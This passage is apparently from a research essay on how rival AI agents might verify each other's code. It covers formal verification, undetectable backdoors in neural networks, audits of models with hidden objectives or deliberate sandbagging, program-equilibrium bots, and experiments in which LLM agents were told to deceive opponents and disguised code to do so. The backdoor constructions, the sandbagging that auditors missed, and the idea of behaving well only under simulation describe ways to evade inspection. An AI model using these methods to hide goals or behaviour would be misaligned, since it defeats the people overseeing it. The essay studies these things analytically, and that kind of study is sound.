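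The Lean figures went out of date within months. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reused 423 of the Lean tasks, on which GPT-5 had scored 22.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 24.6% with the original set-up and no reasoning before it answered. When Yao let it reason, refer to its earlier attempts and search a library of known theorems, it solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model time and tools. A rival with a lot of computing power and a strong motive would presumably do the same.

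Larger programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapted 43 real software projects with 2,705 specifications in total and gave AI agents 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and there were ten projects that no agent completed. The unproved specifications tended to concern facts that hold across a whole system, such as the consistency of a protocol. Agents often tried to prove these one at a time instead of first proving the lemmas that the proofs had in common. A promise like "this agent never attacks B" is also about a whole system. Newer models have appeared since that test, so 27 is best read as a lower limit on what AI can do now.

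With more time and some expert guidance, AI can already verify a complete operating system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching version of Unix with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker checked it, so the researchers did not have to read it, but they had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications.

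Apart from fixes and a few small changes, xv6 was not written with verification in mind, so its proof shows that an agent's conventional code may be provable even if its designers never planned for it. The theorem covers the bytes of the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler separately. It establishes that the system never produces a forbidden output, but not that the system will produce any output at all, or that one process can't leak information to another. A rival would care about these limits, and also that the theorem holds for a model of the hardware, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug as well.

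### Proving the right thing

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing method for generating verified programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of its output on one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal claim about what their results should be, and only 1.9% were tied to a separately written specification. The paper notes that a program outside that 1.9% can still make a meaningful claim, but "verified" usually meant little more than that the program would stop and not break certain basic rules.

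A program can also have a specification that is too weak. Suppose a program has to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even though it should return 7 for the list 5, 3, 7. In a second system, where every program was tied to a specification, Vempaty and colleagues found that 11% to 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from their originals.

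Those were accidents, but a rival would search for weak specifications on purpose. B can protect itself to some extent by writing the specification, as the recipient does in proof-carrying code. B then needs to be intelligent enough to anticipate everything A might do while still meeting the specification. The advantage that proofs give the weaker side doesn't extend to this task, because no checker can determine whether B has asked for the right thing.

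In the Prisoner's Dilemma the specification is easy to write because A has two outputs and one is labelled "cooperate". Outside a game, B would have to define "attack" in terms of the commands A can issue, and the harm a command does depends on the rest of the world. An order for fertiliser might be for farming or for a bomb. A proof can guarantee that A never sends a particular signal to a particular weapon, or that A stays within limits on spending or network access. To guarantee that nothing A does will harm B, a proof would also need a model of the world that both sides accept.

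### Trained networks

Everything above concerns programs with readable instructions. For neural networks, Marcellino's objection applies in full.

Even small neural networks are hard to check. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output *x*. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network's calculations become linear, and checking whether a bad output is possible for that combination is easy. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* combinations of on and off. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. They still verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each by ruling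 out most combinations without trying them.

Later verifiers save effort by calculating a range of possible values for each unit. This is fast but can be inconclusive. Suppose that two units both compute max(0, *x*) for the same *x* between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. A verifier that treats the units separately finds only that each lies between 0 and 1, so it allows any output from −1 to 1. It then has to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can again become unmanageable. By the mid-2020s the best tools could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, typically proving that no slight change to one particular image would alter the network's answer.

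An agent built on a large language model has thousands of times more weights, and its behaviour spans long sequences of actions. The lack of a formal specification may be a bigger obstacle than size. Nobody has formally defined honesty or peacefulness for the text and actions of such a network, so even a fast enough verifier would have no property to prove.

B could settle for a statistical estimate. If it runs A's network in *n* randomly chosen situations and sees no betrayal, it can be 95% confident that the rate of betrayal in such situations is below about 3/*n*. A million runs without betrayal would put the rate below about three in a million, which is far stronger evidence than B needs to pass the 1/5 threshold for cooperation from the first section. But the estimate applies only to situations like the ones B sampled. If A's network can recognise the real encounter from a date, a password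 or some other detail that B cannot fake, even a million tests may give B no evidence of how the network will behave in that encounter.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

B has the weights, but it may not be able to find such a trigger by studying them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no inspector with realistic computing power can do so.

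In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company returns a network that works well on every test, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Formally, planting a backdoor means replacing the normal training procedure with one that produces both a network and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell networks made this way from honestly trained ones. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the inspector may examine.

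In the **black-box** version, the inspector can feed inputs to the network and see the outputs, but cannot look inside. The planter uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The altered network treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, a hidden routine sets the output. Otherwise the network behaves exactly as before. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original.

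This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. But the weights contain the routine that checks signatures, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that an inspector who can read the weights will easily discover it. B would then know that A's network contains a trapdoor, even without being able to use it, and could refuse to deal.

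In the **white-box** version, the inspector sees all the weights, the training data, and even the random numbers that went into training. The planter runs the prescribed training procedure faithfully and tampers only with those random numbers. One of the two constructions uses a network with a single hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ cos(2π(*g*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ)).

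An honest trainer picks each *g* and *b* at random and then trains the weights *w*. The planter instead picks the *g*s so that they share a secret pattern. Adding the key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term, and therefore of the sum, so the network gives the opposite answer.

Each *g* still looks random to anyone who doesn't know the pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems that cryptographers believe are hard, involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar construction, for a neural network that uses max(0, *x*), relies on the difficulty of finding a small hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in a large random graph.

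| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | Outputs for inputs it chooses | Weights, training data and random numbers |
| Which networks | Any classifier | Two types with one hidden layer |
| What the planter changes | Adds a signature check | The random numbers used in training |
| What has to be hard | Reversing a one-way function | Lattice problems, or finding a hidden group |
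| After someone sees a triggered input | They still cannot trigger another | They can trigger any input |

The white-box result is the relevant one for an agent that has shown its code, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only a single layer whose weights follow a known random distribution, which the weights of ordinary trained networks do not. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try it on any real architecture. Other researchers have extended white-box backdoors to arbitrary networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that its text reveals almost nothing beyond its behaviour. The same 2026 paper calls this technique still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more important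 drawback: even the honest networks in that construction have to contain scrambled circuits, so B could refuse to trust any network that contains one.

These results also assume that the inspector has limited computing power and that certain cryptographic problems are hard. Both assumptions might be less safe if B is very capable. The paper on statistically undetectable backdoors seeks a stronger guarantee. "Statistically undetectable" means that honest and backdoored networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so extra computing power gives an inspector practically no help in telling them apart. Where this construction applies, even a superintelligent B could not find the backdoor by examining the weights.

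B would do better to control how the network is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it ran an agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the inspector supplied or that both sides generated together. This would suit two sides building a new agent together. But it takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it assumes that both sides already know which procedure and data to use. An agent that was trained years before it met its rival cannot offer such a proof.

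Two other remedies are meant to disable a backdoor without B having to find it. B might insist on training the network a little further. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network, with one more layer and a similar size, so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged. B might also insist that the network average its answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This blocks any trigger that makes a smaller change than the alterations do. However, A can design a trigger that makes a larger change if it knows the size of the alterations, and very large alterations make the network less accurate on normal inputs.

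A backdoor also needs something to trigger it. If A has handed everything to a successor and shut down, the backdoor is useless unless another party holds the key or the trigger is an event that will happen anyway. The hidden copy that B worried about during joint construction would be an obvious party to hold the key.

### Audits of real weights

Researchers use auditing games to study how often auditors miss the hidden behaviour that people can actually put into large models, since proofs that some backdoors are undetectable do not show this. One team trains a model to have and conceal an objective, behaviour or piece of knowledge, and another team, or an AI agent, tries to discover it. The researchers then compare auditors who have a particular tool with auditors who don't.

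In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

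That is encouraging for B, but B would be in a worse position than those auditors for two reasons. A rival may withhold or falsify its training data, which the auditors had used to good effect. Also, nobody had built the model to beat those particular auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a test with such an opponent. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify these, even with access to the models' internals. Training a model on a single correct demonstration did bring out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so it could cause false accusations.

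*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a doubt about the whole approach. Researchers usually implant the secret with brief, specialised training, and the results can vary a good deal with how they do it. Nobody knows whether a tool that finds implanted secrets would also find objectives that arose during ordinary training. An agent's real goals might be spread through its weights and so be harder to find than an implant, or they might be easier to find because they influence everything it does.

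The audits suggest that access to weights gives an inspector a real advantage over conversation alone, and it may well be enough to raise B's confidence above a threshold like 1/5. But it does not yet give reliable results against an opponent that is trying to hide something. As both sides become more capable, the tools for hiding and for finding will both improve, and there is no good evidence about which will improve faster.

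### Sending a legible representative

If nobody can read agent A's code, A could write a separate program to deal with B on its behalf, short and simple enough for B to verify completely. B could do the same. The two programs would then examine each other and settle the matter, while A and B remained as opaque as before. Humans could use this method too, even though they can't show anyone their source code. Each side has an incentive to send a program that is easy to understand, because a confusing one would get no agreement.

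Proving properties of a purpose-built program instead of a trained network is a good answer to the complaint that neural networks are unreadable, because proofs about such programs succeed much more often. When the agents in the *Vero* tests could choose their own implementation, they sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one. In five such cases they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms.

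A simple representative may also be too simple for a complicated agreement. Tegmark is optimistic about overcoming this limit. He would use powerful networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then move these into verified code, and he conjectures that more intelligent networks can have a larger share of their knowledge moved. This fits the fact that people can write down a modest part of what they know and cats can write down none. But two cases are weak evidence for a claim about superintelligence, and nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

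Another design keeps the network but encloses it in a verified program that limits what it can do. The xv6 theorem covers a similar case, in which a user runs an unverified program inside a restricted environment. The program can print anything, but it cannot damage the kernel or change any files, with a narrow exception for files passed to it already open. Similarly, A could prove that no command from its network reaches a weapon unless certain conditions hold, without proving anything about the network itself. The guarantee fails if the network has another route to the outside world, or if it can do harm with commands that the enclosing program permits.

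The main objection to representatives is that they do not bind the agents that send them. A could send an honest negotiator, built to win concessions and ignorant of A's real plans, and then ignore whatever it agreed to, like the cheat in Nisan's example. A defender of the idea can reply that agents that gain from agreements also gain from being known to honour them, and that a capable agent can learn whether its rival will respect the outcome as it would learn any other fact. But to learn this about A, the rival has to predict what A will do, and the representative was supposed to make that unnecessary.

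The makers therefore need to hand over real resources. In the strongest form, the representative takes control of the resources at stake and makes the decisive move itself, as in Freeman's procedure, so its maker has nothing left to break the agreement with. In a weaker form, the representative holds a deposit that A forfeits after a betrayal. The deposit has to be worth more to A than the betrayal would gain, and it has to be out of A's reach. The representative also has to be able to detect the betrayal. If the betrayal is an attack that leaves A in control of everything, A can take the deposit back.

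Both forms require the same checks on hardware and hidden reserves as any authentic disclosure. Using a representative makes the code's behavior much easier to predict, but B still needs evidence that the code controls what the other agent does. If both sides can get that evidence, they can choose how their representatives should respond to reading each other's code.

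## How mutual disclosure can make cooperation possible

The simplest thing a representative can do with its rival's code is compare it with its own. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that this comparison alone lets two players cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He built on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

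### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz studied program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. Let *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) stand for player 1's average payoff when the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if

*U*₁(*p*, *p*₂) ≤ *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) for every program *p*,

and the same holds for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

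Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, two copies get 5 each. If player 1 changes its copy in any way, even by adding a space, player 2's copy defects, and player 1 gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Any change therefore loses player 1 at least 4. The same is true for player 2, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

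CliqueBot compares the text of two programs, so it doesn't have to predict their behaviour. The comparison always finishes, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle because it applies to what programs do, not to their text. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so players who expect each other to defect can still end up with a payoff of 1 each.

### How much the folk theorem allows

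The same method works in other games. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that much. The players agree on a strategy for each player and all submit the same program, which contains these strategies and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each copy plays its player's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other players' copies hold that player to its minimax value.

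Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a given set of payoffs if and only if some combination of the players' strategies yields those payoffs and each player gets at least its minimax value. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games, but a program game needs only one round.

In Chicken, for example, both drivers get 3 if they both swerve, but this is not an equilibrium when neither can read the other's code. If they can, each driver can submit a program that swerves when the other program's text matches its own and goes straight otherwise. A driver who submits anything else then gets at most 1. Going straight as punishment could leave both drivers with 0, but the theorem does not require punishment to benefit the punisher, because each player fixes its program before the programs read each other.

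The two conditions also allow very unequal deals. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability *q*. Player 1 then averages 5*q* and player 2 averages 6 − *q*. Any *q* of at least 1/5 meets the conditions, so there is a program equilibrium in which player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5.8. Exchanging code cannot create joint gains in matching pennies, because the payoffs always add up to 0. Both minimax values are also 0, so each player can only get 0 in equilibrium.

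In Tennenholtz's version the players randomise separately, which rules out some good outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a game in which each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If they instead choose independently, each with the same probability of fighting, each averages at most 3.125.

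The remedy is a lottery that neither player controls. Each player could submit a 0 or a 1 along with its program. Player 1 fights if the digits are equal, and player 2 fights if they differ. If either player chooses its digit at random, each is equally likely to fight, whatever the other player does. Kalai and colleagues used lotteries of this kind to prove a folk theorem for two-player games that covers outcomes like 5 each. Their players can also decline to commit and choose an action privately. Cooperation is still possible because the other player's program can defect against anyone who declines.

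Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each program respond to the other program itself rather than to the action it takes. CliqueBot does this by comparing its opponent's source code with its own. A more flexible program has to predict its opponent's action, which may depend on what the program itself will do.

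### FairBot and Löb's theorem

More flexible programs are worth developing because exact matching fails over small differences in code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will defect against each other. Players therefore have to agree on every character in advance. Two agents with different goals also cannot have identical source code, so they could use CliqueBot only as a separate program that acts for them.

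LaVictoire and colleagues judged exact matching too fragile for practical use and proposed that programs reason about each other with formal logic. The best-known program of this type is FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The opponent's code can differ completely from FairBot's, as long as the proof exists.

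Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This condition seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues put a version of the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% of them expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to defect.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P* itself.

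Let *P* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* has a proof, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P* itself. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

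The proof of Löb's theorem explains what happens to the regress:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *P* is true".
2. Suppose that Ψ is provable. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of *P*.
3. The code of the FairBots guarantees that if *P* is provable, it is true. So if Ψ is provable, *P* is true. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
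4. Since Ψ is provable, *P* is true, and the system has proved that too.

Each step uses only the fact that some proof exists. It doesn't require two proofs that contain each other, which the people who expected defection thought would be necessary.

### DupocBot and the cost of searching

If no proof exists, an unlimited search never ends, so a real machine needs a limit. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem which implies that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The proof they need has to include *k*, but writing *k* takes only as many characters as it has digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and its length is within the limit once *k* passes some threshold.

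If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who replaces its DupocBot with a program that defects therefore gets 1 instead of 5, and a player who replaces it with a program that cooperates gets at most 5. So a pair of DupocBots is also a program equilibrium.

Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs that follow other rules, such as one from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The rules can also be probabilistic. If two programs each cooperate with probability *q* when they can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, both will cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or at least 90% of the time if *q* is 0.95.

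Searching for a proof can take too long to be practical. The simplest version of DupocBot checks every possible string in alphabetical order until it finds a valid proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^100 strings of length 50 alone, and a real proof would be much longer. But Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they can cooperate in a fraction of a second. The players could therefore find the proof in advance and supply it with their programs, as in proof-carrying code.

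### How a lenient program can lose

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the actions swapped. Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot appears friendlier because it cooperates when it cannot prove what its opponent will do. The reasoning is the same as for two DupocBots. If "both defect" has a proof, both programs find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

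Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates if the limit *k* that the two programs share is large. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens for every shared *k*, in a proof system that they specified.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. If the swap also turns every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length, the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

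Critch and colleagues considered this argument but saw a gap in it, because the two actions might not be interchangeable inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by writing axioms that treat both actions alike. They checked the result and the rest of their framework in Lean. The framework is about 159,000 lines long, and language model agents wrote most of it.

The table gives the payoffs for four programs when *k* is large, with the row player's payoff first.

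| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Always defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 6 | 1, 1 |

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does. The programs differ only in what they do when a search fails, and this difference is worth 6 to DupocBot.

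A rival that knows it will face CupodBot can also exploit it by submitting a program whose defection takes more than *k* characters to prove. Opponents therefore have a reason to write code that is hard to analyse when they face CupodBot and easy to analyse when they face DupocBot.

A program that would cooperate with DupocBot can still fail DupocBot's test. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot has to prove, within *k* characters, that a search of the same size fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists, because that depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. An agent that wants DupocBot's cooperation is therefore safer with a program that has a positive reason to cooperate than with one that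 cooperates because a search failed.

### Running the opponent's program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither ever acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) ends this regress with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies the result.

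Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain contains 19 simulations on average, and fewer than 1% of chains are longer than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates. The program simulating it copies that action, as does each earlier program in the chain. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though each is unlikely to cooperate unconditionally.

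Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program still cooperates 5% of the time (ε = 0.05). The defector then averages 1.25, far less than the 5 it would get by cooperating. More generally, a player who defects with probability *q* averages 5 − *q*(4 − 5ε), so defecting lowers the player's average for any ε below 0.8. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it starts by cooperating and then copies what its opponent did in "the last round", although the earlier rounds are only simulated.

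Simulation's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the opponent's code. As Cooper and colleagues point out, this makes it suitable for large neural networks, which may be impossible to prove things about. However, the method assumes that a program can't tell whether it is being simulated. An agent that can tell could cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real encounter.

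Randomness causes a different problem, which Cooper and colleagues illustrate with a game of trust. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2 always returns $4, it gets $2. But if it has a one-in-four chance of keeping everything in each run, player 1 still sends the money three times out of four, and player 2 averages $2.25, ignoring the small effect of ε.

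Player 1 can fix this by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if player 2 is fair in both, so player 2 no longer gains from being greedy occasionally. This works because player 2 can submit a simple program that is always fair and doesn't simulate anyone. If both programs run several simulations of each other, the number of simulations can grow very quickly.

The number of simulations can also explode in any three-player game. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts nearly two more on average. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the process stops with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05.

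Programs that simulate each other can avoid running forever by reading a shared list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating the others. Otherwise it simulates them with some numbers removed from the start of the list, which lowers their counts, so every chain of simulations eventually reaches zero and stops. The programs also need to save their results, since they would otherwise repeat the same simulations so often that the average running time would be infinite. With a shared list, simulation can produce any payoffs that give each player more than its minimax value, including those that need a joint lottery.

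Without a shared list, some cooperative outcomes are impossible for any programs that rely on simulation. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the other two with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. A pirate's program can defect only when its own chain of simulations is long, and the others can detect this only if their chains are even longer. To deter one pirate, another's chain would have to be longer at least three-quarters of the time, and to deter that second pirate, the first one's chain would have to be longer still. The required lengths keep growing without limit, so no set of programs can meet them all.

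### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

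The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the strategies. When the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. Reasoning step by step helped weaker models a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2% to 79.7%. Newer models would probably do better still, but this task is easier than the one an agent faces in a program game, where it has to predict what its opponent will do after the opponent reads the agent's code.

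Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play each other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents could study each other's previous program before writing the next one, and each program could read its current opponent's code while it ran. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player who takes a coin of the opponent's colour gains 1 point while the opponent loses 2. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponents when this helped.

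All three types of agent generally scored highest against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately. According to another language model that classified the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often. Even so, they did not score much higher than their opponents. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and disguise the prediction code as a simple rule for chasing coins. Meaningless names barely affected the models' predictions in the first test, but that test did not include deliberately misleading names.

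The researchers also used the scores to calculate which types would spread in a population where agents copy those that score well. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Cooperation therefore depended on the game and on which agents were common at the start.

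The agents' programs relied on reading code mostly in the first stage. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had played, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma many settled on variants of tit-for-tat. This limits what the experiment shows about program equilibrium, because the agents could cooperate for the same reasons as in any repeated game.

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to Tennenholtz's idea. Two agents based on the model DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with programs similar to themselves. Over ten matches of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. So approximate matching can work even when the programs' code differs. But both programs came from the same model, and the model's instructions suggested that it start by cooperating and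 use tit-for-tat when in doubt. Unrelated agents with different designs might do worse.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read one agent's code, write the best response to it, and revise that response using error messages and scores. In three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, the agents quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game, where two agents have to gather food together on a grid, their performance varied widely and fell in the later stages. None of these games gives an agent a reason to betray its partner, so the results measure coordination rather than trust between rivals.

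### What the theory assumes

All the equilibria above depend on authenticity, meaning that the program a player shows is the one it runs. The rules of a program game guarantee this. Without that guarantee, a player could cheat as in Nisan's example, by showing a copy of CliqueBot and running a program that defects. Proofs about the displayed program, or simulations of it, would not help the opponent because a different program is running. Much the same problem arises if a program can see only part of its opponent.

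The agents also need enough computing power. An agent that uses simulation has to run its rival, along with whatever memory and inputs affect the rival's choice, and with an ε of 0.05 it has to support a chain of about 20 runs. A much smaller agent may be unable to do this. Proofs are easier for the weaker agent because it can check a proof that its rival supplies, but someone still has to find the proof.

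Another assumption is that both players know the game. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier research on these programs neglected private information. For instance, a program can't reliably punish a player down to its minimax value without information about that player's payoffs.

Even if these assumptions hold, the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria. If player 1 submits a CliqueBot that offers 5 to each player, and player 2 submits one that offers 1 to player 1 and 5.8 to player 2, both get 1 because the programs' texts differ. FairBot avoids this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is designed to reach mutual cooperation and cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it. In Chicken or a negotiation over territory, several outcomes may be good for both sides, but each side will prefer a different one.

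Some evidence suggests that cooperative programs can win out in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs, including the four in the table above. In some equilibria both players always cooperate, in some they never do, and in one they both cooperate 11 times out of 18. Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot. The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. All of these populations ended in full cooperation, and 97.5% did when two more programs were added. But the researchers chose which programs could compete, so no new program could enter and exploit them.

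Two powerful agents that meet only once have no population of earlier players to settle which equilibrium they play. The theory also assumes that they submit their programs at the same moment, which they may not do. If one agent visibly commits to its program first, it can choose the equilibrium that suits it best, because its rival can only respond to the finished program. For example, if the first agent submits a CliqueBot that would give it 5.7 and its rival 1.5, the rival does best to accept, since any other program would bring it at most 1.

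## When being read is an advantage and when it is a cost

The programs in the previous section all read each other. Reading can also be one-sided, if a rival steals an agent's code or the agent publishes its code without seeing the rival's. One-sided reading can help or harm the exposed agent, depending on the game, and in some games it harms the reader.

### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

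Suppose the column player in matching pennies can read the row player's program. If the program follows a fixed rule, such as alternating between heads and tails, the column player can run the same rule and show the opposite side, so the row player loses 1 every round. As the first section explained, on average a program that shows heads at random 60% of the time loses 0.2 per round, and one that flips a fair coin loses nothing as long as the reader can't predict the toss.

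A program that shows heads with probability *p* averages 2*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. An opponent that reads the code picks whichever is worse for the program, which then averages −|2*p* − 1|. The program's exploitability, meaning its loss compared with the 0 it could have guaranteed, is therefore |2*p* − 1|, which is zero only when *p* = 1/2.

The same holds in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions, because of the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let *U*(*p*, *q*) be the row player's average payoff when the row player uses mixed strategy *p* and the column player uses *q*. Every such game has a value *v* for which

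max over *p* of [min over *q* of *U*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *U*(*p*, *q*)] = *v*.

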